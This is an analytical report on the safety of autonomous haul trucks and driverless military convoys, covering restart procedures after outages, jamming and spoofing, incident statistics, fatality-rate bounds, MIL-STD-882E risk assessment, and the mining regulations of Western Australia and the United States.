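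In *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* (Australia's Mining Monthly), the state's chief coal mines inspector, Jacques le Roux, said the equipment had no defects. The truck carried out an order given before the outage, and nothing made it wait until the excavator was ready. Jason Hill, a safety representative of the mining union, argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. That is a good rule for restarts, but applying it to a whole pit at all times would stop most work, because people are on foot somewhere in the pit every day.

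The evidence from Christmas Creek, Fortescue's iron ore mine in Western Australia, is weaker. On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck reversed slowly into a parked one, and its back corner hit the parked truck's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. Early reports, including *Not so autonomous*, linked the collision to a Wi-Fi dropout. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed and said the company's trucks had travelled 24.7 million kilometres safely since 2012. The regulator was still discussing the investigation with Fortescue after the Jimblebar collision that March, according to ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines attract Department of Mines*.

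An anonymous reader of AMSJ objected that the mine's Caterpillar system stops any truck that has been offline for a set time. The reader argued that a moving truck must therefore have had a link, and blamed its sensors or the mine's procedures. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out an outage that set up the collision, for example by causing the control system to miss the parked truck. Fortescue said nobody was at risk, but operators go into the driver's cab to recover a truck after an outage.

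### Clear states and a controlled restart

In the Report 286 and Goonyella cases, people treated a temporary stop as a final one. A truck that is waiting looks the same as one that is switched off, unless its lights or a screen show the difference. Every mine needs a short list of states that its staff can recognise from the ground:

| State | What could set the truck moving | Safe to approach? |
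|---|---|---|
| Waiting for another vehicle or boundary | The vehicle leaves, or someone switches it off | No |
| Stopped by a lost link | The link returns | No |
| Suspended by a controller | A person's command | Only with the area locked as well |
| Engine off and brakes on, with restart blocked | Someone aboard or authorised to restart it | Yes, after checking the lights |

On factory machines, resetting an emergency stop generally must not restart the machine. Mines could apply the same rule to trucks, so that the return of a signal only allows a restart and a person has to order it. If an outage stops all 25 trucks that one controller looks after and each check takes two minutes, the last truck waits 50 minutes. Checking one area at a time would be much faster, because a single roll call covers every truck there. A mine could also let trucks resume by themselves after a dropout of a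 few seconds, if that is too short for anyone to leave a vehicle and reach a truck.

The brakes must also hold for as long as the truck is stopped. In 2018, a crewed BHP ore train made an automatic emergency stop on a downhill stretch in Western Australia. An hour later, before the driver had set enough handbrakes, control devices shut down and released the brakes on most of the cars, according to Rail Express' *Reasons for runaway train*. The train ran more than 90 kilometres in about 40 minutes with nobody aboard, averaging about 135 km/h, until BHP deliberately derailed it. A driverless truck on a ramp therefore needs brakes that stay on without power, air pressure or a signal.

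The following checklist for restarting after an outage comes mainly from the three collisions and near misses:

1. Tell everyone by radio that the trucks may move at any time, and keep people in their vehicles.
2. Find out from the control system why each truck stopped. Don't assume that trucks standing together stopped for the same reason.
3. Suspend every truck in the area before anyone approaches one or switches off a nearby vehicle.
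4. If a truck has to move before the network is back, drive it remotely or have it follow another vehicle. DMIRS asked mines to consider both. If someone must board, check the truck's mode lights first.
5. Wait until the link has been steady for a set time.
6. Get a spoken reply from every person in the area. Excavator operators should confirm that they are in their seats and ready.
7. Cancel the orders from before the outage and issue new ones. Check behind any truck whose next move is to reverse.
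8. Release one truck at a time, with a horn signal and enough delay for a person beside it to get clear.
9. Record any override, who approved it and when it ended.

The Queensland inspectorate also asked whether mines had considered a sensor that detects an empty excavator seat. This would be a useful backup at loading points like Goonyella's, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to call.

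### Why a convoy can't always stop

A convoy that stops for every fault can be in more danger than one that keeps moving. McKay raised this concern in the RAND study. If the tenth of 21 trucks stops on a road too narrow for passing, the eleven behind it must stop as well.

Ordinary spacing software would make this worse. If it shortens the gaps as the trucks slow, to 5 metres at a standstill, those eleven trucks will close up into about 160 metres of road, and attackers who can cover 300 metres could reach all of them. At 100-metre gaps they would be spread over more than a kilometre. Convoy software therefore needs a separate, much larger gap for halts in dangerous places.

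McKay's solution was to keep a soldier in each truck to drive around the obstacle. In Theisen's account, the Army's system also had a soldier in the next truck, who could authorise it to take over if the leader broke down or was hit. Under the Army's present plan, one soldier leads four driverless trucks, so nobody is in the next truck. Either another crew must be able to take control of the four by radio, or the trucks need orders in advance, such as to drive to an agreed meeting point.

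The commander could set these orders for each stretch of road before leaving. In a town under friendly control, a truck that loses its link should stop. On a road where an ambush is likely, it could carry on slowly to the meeting point if its sensors and position fix are good. A truck that can't see ahead should stop in either place, even though the army may lose it, because driving it blind could kill a bystander.

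Convoys could also repeat the near miss in Report 286. A relief driver may have to walk to an empty truck that is stuck. If jamming stopped the truck, the signal may return as the driver reaches the door, perhaps because soldiers have switched off their own jammer. The truck should therefore stay still, even after the signal returns, until the driver or the convoy commander releases it. This rule would not hold up trucks under fire, because trucks with orders to keep going would not have stopped for the jamming.

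### Satellite jamming, radio jamming and hacking

Signals from distant navigation satellites are very weak when they arrive, and a fairly small transmitter can drown them out. An enemy can also spoof a receiver by sending false signals that make it report the wrong position. Lacaze told GPS World that accurate inertial navigation makes spoofing hard, because the software can detect when the satellite and inertial positions differ. If the satellite position jumps 30 metres sideways while the motion sensors show a truck driving straight, the truck can ignore the satellites. A slow shift is harder to detect. A false signal that moves the position by a metre per kilometre stays within the drift Lacaze gives for his own system, so the truck needs landmarks to detect it.

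Radio jamming can cut the remote driver's link or stop followers from receiving the leader's trail. The Army's trucks can then use sensors to follow the vehicle directly ahead, though sideways errors build up along the line. Jamming can also come from one's own side. In Euromaidan Press's *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, Ukrainian soldiers said some robots lost radio control when a friendly drone flew nearby.

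Hacking is potentially worse than jamming, because a jammed vehicle usually stops or wanders, while a hacked one may follow the enemy's commands. Luber and Navas warn that intruders could put malicious code into poorly secured vehicles or take them over. The Army's robotics centre puts the same hardware on all its convoy trucks to simplify maintenance, so one flaw could affect every truck. Attackers could also target the learning software, and Northeastern University's *CONVOY* project studies attacks on how it classifies sensor data. A truck should at least reject any order to move, or any software update, that it can't verify as coming from its own unit.

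A link can also disappear because its provider restricts it. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, began to lose their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 percent below the previous month's average, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026).

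The restrictions reportedly ended on 24 October, and President Zelensky announced their return on 12 November. SpaceX denied imposing any and blamed a technical problem, but two soldiers interviewed for *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) said the limits still applied in mid-November. Supply robots move far too slowly for such a speed limit to affect them, but a convoy truck on a good road would be close to the lower limit. An army that relies on a satellite link should therefore find out who can restrict it.

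### How crews in Ukraine keep control

Starlink is the standard way to steer Ukraine's ground robots over long distances, although units usually have to fit the terminals themselves. The connection is often slow, so operators get a poor picture. In July, the South China Morning Post reported that Russia had responded with powerful jammers (*Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones*, 2026). By November Russia was building more and camouflaging them, and the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that each covers about 25 square kilometres (Mukhina, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, 2026).

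Crews therefore need another link. They can use ordinary radio, and a drone overhead can relay the signal past hills and buildings. Some robots trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Jamming has no effect on a cable, but its length limits the robot's range, and shellfire or rough ground can cut it, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Workshops in Ukrainian brigades change frequencies and software when Russian jamming changes. Soldiers also complained of antennas that shook loose and of a safety switch that rough ground could trip.

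A robot could drive itself a short distance through a jammed area to where its link works again. A jammed circle of 25 square kilometres is about 5.6 kilometres across, so a robot moving at 5 km/h would need more than an hour to cross it. With the drift Lacaze gives for his system, it would be 5.6 metres off course by then, which may be close enough to reconnect but not to stay on a narrow track between mines. Cheap robots would probably drift further, and they would also have to detect shell holes and wreckage without help.

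So far the robots' autonomy mostly covers narrower tasks, such as marking enemy positions on the operator's screen. Forterra says it has completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine (Ceder, 2026, *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*), but the count doesn't show how much of the driving the software did. Kuragina thinks the most realistic alternative to Starshield is a mix of communication links plus more autonomy, because an independent satellite network would take years to build.

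### Losses and recovery

The highest reported failure rate comes from a Ukrainian officer, cited in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, who said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. The officer blamed Russian drones and rough terrain, so better links would not solve most of the problem. That rate can't be typical. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, and its robots carry up to about 200 kilograms a trip, so it needed roughly 1,000 successful trips. If only one trip in five succeeded, the brigade would have had to attempt about 5,000, which is most of the 7,000 or so missions that all Ukrainian forces ran in a month.

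Other reports suggest that many robots survive repeated trips. One Termit carrier made 18 trips in a month, travelling for 88.5 hours. The Azov Brigade delivers 20 to 25 tons a month by robot, and its operators report losing more than ten robots to Russian drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*. If those losses also occurred over a month, the brigade delivers about 2 tons for each robot lost, or roughly ten trips with 200-kilogram loads.

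Stopping does not protect a robot for long. Crews avoid moving robots in daylight because drones easily spot movement, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). A robot named Dream stopped halfway through a delivery when its crew learned of an enemy drone, and about an hour later an attack set its cargo on fire, DW reported. The brigade commander thought mechanics could probably repair the robot. Units can spread the risk by sending smaller loads along several routes, according to War on the Rocks, but one battalion commander had seen crews use the same route for half a year.

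A lost link is most dangerous when someone has to go out to the machine. On Rivero's bomb-disposal team, communications failure was the most common reason for a failed mission, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. A supply robot carrying water is rarely worth that risk, so a unit should leave it until dark or until another robot can tow it. If a robot stops with a wounded soldier aboard, others will probably go out to help, so evacuation robots should be the first to get a second, independent link.

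## Showing that the vehicles are safe enough

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, a Curtin study in the *World Safety Journal* (2022), is the best direct comparison of crewed and driverless haul trucks. It covers 998 incidents at one mine in financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was replacing drivers with software. Crewed trucks had 566 of the incidents and driverless trucks had 432. Crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 10 percent fewer.

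Two later publications cite the same paper for a much larger improvement. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who name the mine as Jimblebar, wrote that its incident rate fell by more than 90 percent over the period, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues repeated the claim. The paper gives both figures, but the larger one is weak evidence.

### Ten percent or ninety percent

The 10 percent is the difference between the two fleets over the whole period, while the 90 percent is the change for the whole mine, both fleets together, between the first and last years.

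| Financial year | Incidents per million truck hours, whole mine |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589 |
| 2015 | 858 |
| 2016 | 724 |
| 2017 | 540 |
| 2018 | 51 |

The mine's rate could in principle have dropped steeply while the gap between the fleets stayed small, if crewed and driverless trucks had both become much safer. That would be evidence that the mine was better run, rather than that driverless trucks are safer than crewed ones. The mine only began operating in 2013, so its roads and staff were new when the count started.

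The yearly rates are also inconsistent with the totals. The two fleets' rates imply about 585,000 hours of crewed driving and 499,000 hours of driverless driving. The 998 incidents over those 1.08 million hours work out to 921 per million hours, which matches the researchers' average for the mine. But all five yearly rates are below 921, and an average can't be higher than every rate that goes into it.

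The rate for 2018 looks the least reliable. By 2017 the rate had fallen only 8 percent from its 2014 level, so nearly all of the 90 percent drop comes from 2018. The researchers found that driverless incidents rose as the driverless fleet grew, so 2018 probably had at least the yearly average of 86. At 51 incidents per million hours, 86 incidents would take 1.7 million hours of driving, more than both fleets drove in all five years. The yearly rates may use a different count of hours. Until someone publishes the hours and incidents for each year, the 90 percent figure is too weak to justify a purchase.

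The 10 percent difference agrees with the totals but is small enough to be chance. If the incidents are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is √(1/566 + 1/432), or 0.064. The 95 percent range is then from 21 percent fewer incidents with driverless trucks to 1 percent more.

### Different trucks, different incidents

The two fleets differ much more in the kinds of incident they had. The rates below are the researchers' counts divided by the hours calculated above.

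| Kind of incident | Crewed trucks | Per million hours | Driverless trucks | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
| Truck left its lane | Not a category | – | 190 | 381 |
| Detection of a possible collision | Not a category | – | 135 | 271 |
| All incidents | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |

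The strongest result in the Curtin study was that injuries per hour were 97 percent lower with driverless trucks. Drivers of the other trucks mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks, such as when an excavator dropped a heavy load into the tray or the truck hit rough ground. The three people hurt around driverless trucks were doing jobs that people still do when a truck has no driver. One strained a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, one was testing a truck when its retarder (a braking device) came on suddenly, and one touched a spinning lidar that seemed to be still.

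The 10 percent probably understates the difference, because the two fleets didn't record the same things. Three quarters of the driverless incidents were lane departures or detections of a possible collision, which a truck's computer can log automatically. A human driver who brakes for a grader is unlikely to report it. Without the collision detections, the driverless rate drops to about 595, 39 percent below the crewed rate. Contact with another machine is a fairer comparison, because it leaves damage that someone has to explain. Those incidents were 71 percent less frequent with driverless trucks.

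Mining companies also report fewer collisions and near misses with driverless trucks. BHP says Jimblebar has 75 percent fewer collisions than its mines with crewed trucks. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at driverless sites and 2.76 at crewed ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the gap.

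None of these rates measure how bad an incident could have been. When Pascoe first searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, some driverless truck incidents that he knew about were missing. Staff had filed a significant portion of them as "financial". A safety report that counts only incidents with a safety label can therefore make a driverless fleet look better than it is. A driverless truck that slides into the oncoming lane may damage only a tyre, but the same slide could kill someone in a pickup coming the other way. Mines should grade each incident by what would have happened if a crewed vehicle had been there, as well as by the damage.

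### What a record without deaths can show

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare for one mine to measure. A long record without any still puts a limit on the death rate. Suppose deaths happen at random at a rate of r per kilometre. The chance of having none in N kilometres is

e^(−rN)

The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rN is about 3, and the limit is

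r = 3/N

*Not so autonomous* reports that Fortescue's vehicles covered 24.7 million kilometres. If nobody died over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate is 3 divided by 24.7 million, or about 12 deaths per 100 million kilometres. In the United States, crashes involving large trucks killed about 5,500 people in 2023, and large trucks covered roughly 530 billion kilometres, which is about 1 death per 100 million kilometres. Fortescue's record would therefore be compatible with any death rate from zero to about 12 times that of American road trucks.

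Caterpillar's *Milestone* announced in September 2022 that trucks using its system had travelled nearly 200 million kilometres without a lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work). This longer record lowers the limit to about 1.5. Fortescue's trucks use the same system, so the two distances overlap and can't be added.

| Distance without a death | Upper limit per 100 million km |
|---|---|
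| 24.7 million km (Fortescue, 2019) | 12 |
| 200 million km (Caterpillar, 2022) | 1.5 |
| 300 million km | 1.0, the American road truck rate |
| 700 million km | 0.43, a rough guess at the rate for crewed mine trucks |

Caterpillar had more than 550 driverless trucks in 2022 and 827 in 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Cat's 2025 reports highlight AI push, automation growth and slow safety results*. If each truck covers 90,000 kilometres a year, the fleet's total distance passed 300 million kilometres some time in 2024. If there had been no deaths by then, its trucks would have been at least as safe per kilometre as American road trucks.

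That is an easy standard for a mine, because its trucks rarely encounter members of the public. Crewed mine trucks are the better comparison. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Nobody has published the distance those trucks drove, but if the state had about 1,000 haul trucks each driving 90,000 kilometres a year, the rate was roughly 0.43 fatal incidents per 100 million kilometres. Caterpillar's fleet would need to drive about 700 million kilometres without a death to show that it is safer, and would reach that distance around 2030.

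A record with one death can still put an upper limit on the death rate. The limit is about 4.7/N after N kilometres, so one death in 200 million kilometres gives a limit of 2.4 deaths per 100 million kilometres. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, but software updates change the trucks, and a mine that mixes driverless trucks with hundreds of crewed vehicles is more dangerous than the sites where most of the early distance was driven.

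### Whether anyone has died

By December 2026 no mining company or regulator appears to have confirmed a death in a collision with a driverless haul truck. Recent deaths around haul trucks have involved crewed ones, or the regulator hasn't said:

- A passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with a haul truck at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland on 24 July 2026. The truck had a driver, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026).
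- A haul truck operator in the United States died in a collision with another haul truck on 6 July 2026. MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) does not mention whether the other truck had a driver.
- A driver died when a haul truck went over the bank at the edge of a road and into a flooded pit, according to MSHA's *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025).

An empty cab would have prevented the death in the flooded pit but would not have protected the passenger at Peak Downs, who was outside the truck.

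The absence of a confirmed death is stronger evidence in the United States than in China. MSHA issues a public alert after mine deaths, so a death involving a driverless truck in the United States would be hard to miss. China has more than half of the world's driverless mine trucks, but outsiders have much less information about accidents there, so a death could easily go unnoticed abroad.

Makers' claims also need checking. Caterpillar said in *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) that its trucks had moved more than 8.6 billion tonnes with "no reported injuries". But the water cart driver in the 2014 collision at Jimblebar, which has used Caterpillar's system since 2013, had minor injuries. The three injured technicians in the Curtin study also worked at that mine. Caterpillar may have meant lost-time injuries, as it did in 2022, but the 2024 claim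 is wrong as worded.

### What the public record leaves out

Published incident reports are hard to use, as one week in British Columbia shows. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) lists 20 incidents for 22 to 28 December 2025, six of which involved driverless haul trucks. In five of the six, an empty truck slid into the oncoming lane, in one case after 123 metres. In the sixth, a worker boarded a truck without the required protection. Two loaded trucks also slid that week. One of them hit another truck, and one of the two operators needed a first-aid check for back injuries.

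The summary doesn't show whether driverless trucks slide more often, because it doesn't give the number of trucks or the hours they drove. All five slides could have happened on one icy day at one mine. It also leaves out whether anyone was near the oncoming lane, which made the difference between a bent guardrail and a death. British Columbia requires each mine to report its employees' working hours every year, but driverless trucks reduce those hours without reducing the driving. Regulators would need truck hours or kilometres, listed separately for crewed and driverless fleets.

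Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports internationally and found detailed ones only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 American reports from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment. That is weak evidence of safety, because American mines had few driverless trucks at the time.

Independent research is just as scarce. Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, was the first evaluation of its kind, and Pascoe had worked on introducing driverless haulage. That experience helped in interpreting terse incident reports, but it also means the thesis is not an outside audit. The researchers had to judge from the descriptions whether a truck was involved and what had gone wrong, so it would be useful for a second team to check the results against the same records, particularly the yearly rates.

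Robotaxi companies have to disclose more. Under an order that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued in 2021 and relaxed in 2025, companies must report serious crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads within five days. These include crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA publishes the reports and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can work out Waymo's crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers. The order doesn't cover roads closed to the public, such as those in mines and port yards, and many oilfield roads.

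Mines could follow the same model at little cost, because their control systems already record every kilometre and every emergency stop. Companies may worry that a rival or a newspaper will misuse the numbers. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing combined totals for several mines.

### How an army decides without the mileage

An army can't build a comparable record before it uses its trucks. If the 41 trucks planned for the US Army's first driverless unit each drove 200 kilometres every day, they would need a century to cover 300 million kilometres. The Army therefore has to rely on hazard analysis, tests and limits on use, which make up most of a safety case.

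The American armed forces use a safety standard called MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Under it, engineers list everything about a system that could cause harm, rate how severe and how likely each outcome is, and look for ways to reduce the risk. They then check that the fixes work, and an official formally accepts whatever risk is left. Engineers keep the list up to date for as long as the system is in use.

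For a convoy, the hazard list would include a truck that fails to see a person, a truck that starts while someone is climbing aboard, a following truck that cuts a corner and drives over a roadside bomb, and a convoy that halts within range of attackers. The standard combines the severity and likelihood of each hazard in a matrix. The likelihoods below are the standard's suggested numbers for the life of one item, here one truck.

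| Likelihood | Catastrophic: death | Critical: permanent partial disability | Marginal: lost work day | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
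| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

### One convoy hazard worked through

A person who steps into the gap between two trucks could be killed, so the severity is catastrophic, and changing the software cannot reduce it. The likelihood has to be estimated. For example, if a truck drives 100,000 kilometres in its life and someone steps in front of it once every 10,000 kilometres, it has ten such encounters. If it fails to stop in one encounter out of 200, the expected number of deaths is 10/200, or 0.05 per truck. That likelihood is "probable", so the risk is high in the matrix.

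Under the standard, designers should remove a hazard if they can, then change the design to lower the risk, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. A commander can't remove people from a civilian road, but the Army could fit a second type of sensor, limit the trucks' speed in villages and choose routes that avoid markets. If these measures halved the encounters to five and cut the failures to one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would drop to 0.0005 per truck. That counts as "remote", so the risk would fall to "serious".

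The Army would then have to show that the failure rate is that low, which by the 3/N rule takes 30,000 test encounters without a failure. At 100 a day with a dummy on a test track, that would take most of a year, so engineers would run most of the encounters in simulation and use the track to check that the simulation is realistic. The estimate of how often people step out is harder to test because it depends on the country.

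The matrix's "remote" row also covers likelihoods that differ by a factor of 1,000, so a truck could become a hundred times safer without changing its rating. Even a small risk per truck adds up across a fleet. At 0.0005 deaths per truck over its life, the first 41 trucks would cause about 0.02 deaths, and the 410 that the Army once planned to have by fiscal 2029 would cause about 0.2.

MIL-STD-882E rates software separately, because software doesn't wear out at a predictable rate the way a brake does. A flaw in the code affects every truck and causes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. How thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software depends on how much control it has and how bad the result could be. Software that brakes a truck with nobody able to step in falls into the strictest class. If the result could be death, the software stays in that class even when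 a soldier in the cab has time to intervene.

### Accepting the remaining risk, and the safety release

Under Pentagon policy, the larger the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, the executive above that manager accepts a serious one, and the service's top acquisition official accepts a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree. In the worked example, the executive would therefore have to sign. The rule forces a named person to read the hazard list, but their signature isn't evidence that the estimates in it are right.

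Soldiers can't take part in a trial until the Army's test command issues a safety release. The release lists the known hazards and the conditions for using the equipment. For a convoy truck, it might require a safety driver in every cab, cap the speed at 40 km/h, ban night driving and keep people on foot a set distance away. Fielding the truck requires a separate safety confirmation based on the test results.

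Staged trials then relax the conditions one at a time. A sensible sequence starts on a test track with dummies, then moves to a closed road with a safety driver. The trucks can next drive the closed road with no one in the cab, and only later drive among civilians, with the safety driver back on board. The Army's self-driving cars at Fort Benning are following a similar path. Results from each stage justify only a small next step. For example, a thousand dry kilometres on a flat base road are little evidence that a truck can safely drive a wet mountain pass.

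Before fielding driverless trucks, an army can measure how often they get stuck, but it cannot drive them far enough to measure how often they kill people. For a convoy out of Kuwait to need help only once in ten trips, its trucks would have to drive about 54,000 kilometres, on average, for each time one gets stuck. To show that they can, they would have to drive three times as far, 162,000 kilometres, without one getting stuck. Forty-one trucks driving 200 kilometres a day could do that in 20 days.

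Safety drivers make the truck's failures harder to count, because cautious drivers take over when the truck would have coped. Engineers have to replay each takeover in simulation to see what the software would have done. Counting every takeover makes the truck look worse than it is, but letting the company that built the software decide which ones count may make it look better. The test command should set the rules for counting takeovers before the trial starts.

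### Does the truck only have to beat an ambush?

Supporters of driverless convoys can argue that the trucks don't need to be as safe as a robotaxi, only to put people in less danger than convoys with human drivers, who face both ambushes and ordinary crashes. The US Government Accountability Office counted 3,753 non-combat accidents involving Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles from fiscal 2010 to 2019, in which 123 service members died. Supporters can also argue that more drivers will be hurt while an army perfects the software.

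In Iraq in fiscal 2007, one person was killed or wounded for about every 38.5 fuel convoys. If the sixteen fuel trucks in the planners' convoy had been driverless and empty of people, 32 of its 48 people would not have had to travel. Assuming everyone ran the same risk, that would have prevented one casualty in about 58 convoys. Over 58 convoys, the sixteen trucks would drive about 335,000 kilometres on the 362-kilometre leg out of Kuwait. They could therefore have killed or injured one bystander every 335,000 kilometres and harmed only as many people as they spared.

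That is about 300 people per 100 million kilometres. Crashes with large trucks in the United States kill or injure about 30 over the same distance. By this reasoning, the Army could have used trucks ten times as dangerous as American road trucks and claimed that it had caused no net harm. The figure would be lower for a longer route, but soldiers would still benefit while the risk would fall on civilians who live beside the road. Those civilians did not agree to the exchange and get nothing from it.

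Crewed convoys endanger civilians too, so the objection doesn't mean driverless trucks must be harmless. In Iraq, drivers who feared an ambush were reluctant to stop, and gunners sometimes fired on cars that came too close. A driverless truck that brakes for a child might well be safer for people on the road, because nobody aboard is afraid of dying. A fair test is therefore whether it hurts civilians less often than a crewed truck would on the same road. An army could partly check this by running both kinds of truck on the same routes in trials and comparing how closely they pass people and how hard they brake.

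MIL-STD-882E doesn't separate the two groups. It rates severity by the harm, regardless of who suffers it, and puts financial loss on the same scale. A fire that destroys an empty truck worth $1.2 million with nobody nearby rates as critical, the same as an accident in which a bystander loses a hand. The Army therefore needs to keep its stricter limit for bystanders outside the standard's risk matrix, so that saving trucks or soldiers can't offset harm to civilians.

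The comparison with ambush is reasonable on a road that only soldiers use, because the troops at risk from the trucks are largely the ones who gain. The trucks should pass the stricter test before they use a road with civilian traffic. Commanders would also need a limit on how often they send the trucks out, because a unit that no longer risks losing a crew with each truck may send more convoys down worse roads. The number of people hurt could then rise even if each truck is safer than the one it replaced.

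## Settling which rules apply and who may approve driverless running

The evidence in a safety case matters only if someone has the authority to act on it. In a mine, that is usually a manager at the company that runs the trucks. In an army it is a commander or a senior official, and on a public road it is often a government agency. The law also settles who may inspect or stop the vehicles and who pays if one hurts somebody.

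### Mines in Western Australia

Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 treats driverless and crewed trucks alike. A mine operator must keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and the Act sets no test that a truck must pass. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) explains that state regulations class the roads where machines drive as a principal mining hazard, one that could plausibly kill several people, so the operator must have a plan to manage them. The code defines mobile plant to include any self-propelled machine, with or without a driver, and recommends that the site's own senior executive approve the traffic plan.

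An operator may depart from an approved code if another method is at least as safe. But a court can use the code as evidence of what was known about a risk, and an inspector can cite it in a notice. An improvement notice requires the operator to fix a fault by a deadline, and a prohibition notice stops the activity until the operator has dealt with the danger.

Western Australia also has a code for driverless machines, approved in September 2015. The state began work on it because the 1994 mining safety act did not specifically cover such machines, according to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*. Mine operators, manufacturers and officials drafted it together. The code, from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, says driverless work should be at least as safe as crewed work could reasonably be expected to be, even when the trucks lose contact with the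 control system. Suppliers should tell the operator which risks remain in their product and how to test it. The operator should build this information into the site's procedures and record every change to the system.

The code also describes a project management plan, which the company files with the regulator. The plan covers the control room, navigation, commissioning tests, emergency response and how the operator will investigate failures. A working mine that goes driverless should file an addendum, because this is a substantial change under the code.

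The code does not cover trains, simple remote control or remote operations centres. It therefore did not apply to the 2024 collision between two of Rio Tinto's driverless trains, and a mine with controllers in a distant city needs other guidance for their work.

*Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, published by the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum in 2015, was issued under the 1994 Act, which the 2020 Act replaced for mines in March 2022. The state's web page for the code still cited the old Act in February 2025, but ABLIS, a government guide for businesses, lists the code under the new law. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls the safety management system that mines now need "only vaguely comparable" to the old plan. An operator that follows only the 2015 code has probably not done enough, though the code's safety benchmark and list of hazards are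 still useful.

The code's list of reportable events is also useful because it covers events whether or not anyone is hurt. A mine should report a truck that leaves its zone through a malfunction, starts before the area is clear, or fails to stop or change speed on command. It need not report one that fails to start. The two trucks that drove off in December 2019 as workers went to board them fit the second description. The 2020 Act requires immediate notice of deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous incidents, and the mines regulations add other events. The operator has to match the code's list to these rules.

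ISO 17757, the international safety standard for driverless earthmoving and mining machines, covers the whole system, including stopping, positioning, digital maps, obstacle detection, radio links and access to the zone. ISO issued it in 2017 and revised it in 2019. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a mine should write it into the purchase contract and ask the supplier for the test results that support any claim to meet it.

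### American mines

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 does not require a mine to get approval for a driverless haul truck on the surface. MSHA's rules are worded for vehicles with a driver. For example, one requires operators of mobile equipment to keep control of it while it is moving, so when the cab is empty, the mine has to decide which controller or supervisor counts as the operator. In December 2023 MSHA issued a rule that requires mines to have a written safety programme for surface mobile equipment. The programme must include looking at new technologies that could improve safety, but mines don't have to adopt them.

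MSHA has strong powers once the trucks are running. Its inspectors must visit each surface mine at least twice a year and can come unannounced. They can order people out of an area in imminent danger, and after an accident they can control what happens at the scene. A mine must tell MSHA within 15 minutes of learning of a death or of an injury that could kill. A collision between two empty trucks generally doesn't meet MSHA's definition of an accident, so the agency would probably miss a crash like the one at Jimblebar in 2019.

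### Private industrial roads

A company that runs driverless trucks on its own gated road in the United States generally needs no permission from a vehicle regulator, but workplace law still applies. The employer must protect workers from serious recognised hazards. It must report a work-related death to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within eight hours and a worker's admission to hospital within 24. The road's owner and the trucking company should agree in writing on who can close the road, who clears a stopped truck and who pays for damage.

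Road law can apply to privately owned roads. Federal motor-carrier rules, which cover commercial trucks in interstate trade, define a highway as any road open to public travel, whether on public or private property. A road may count if an ordinary car can use it and it has no restrictive gate or prohibitive sign. An oilfield operator therefore has to check each entrance.

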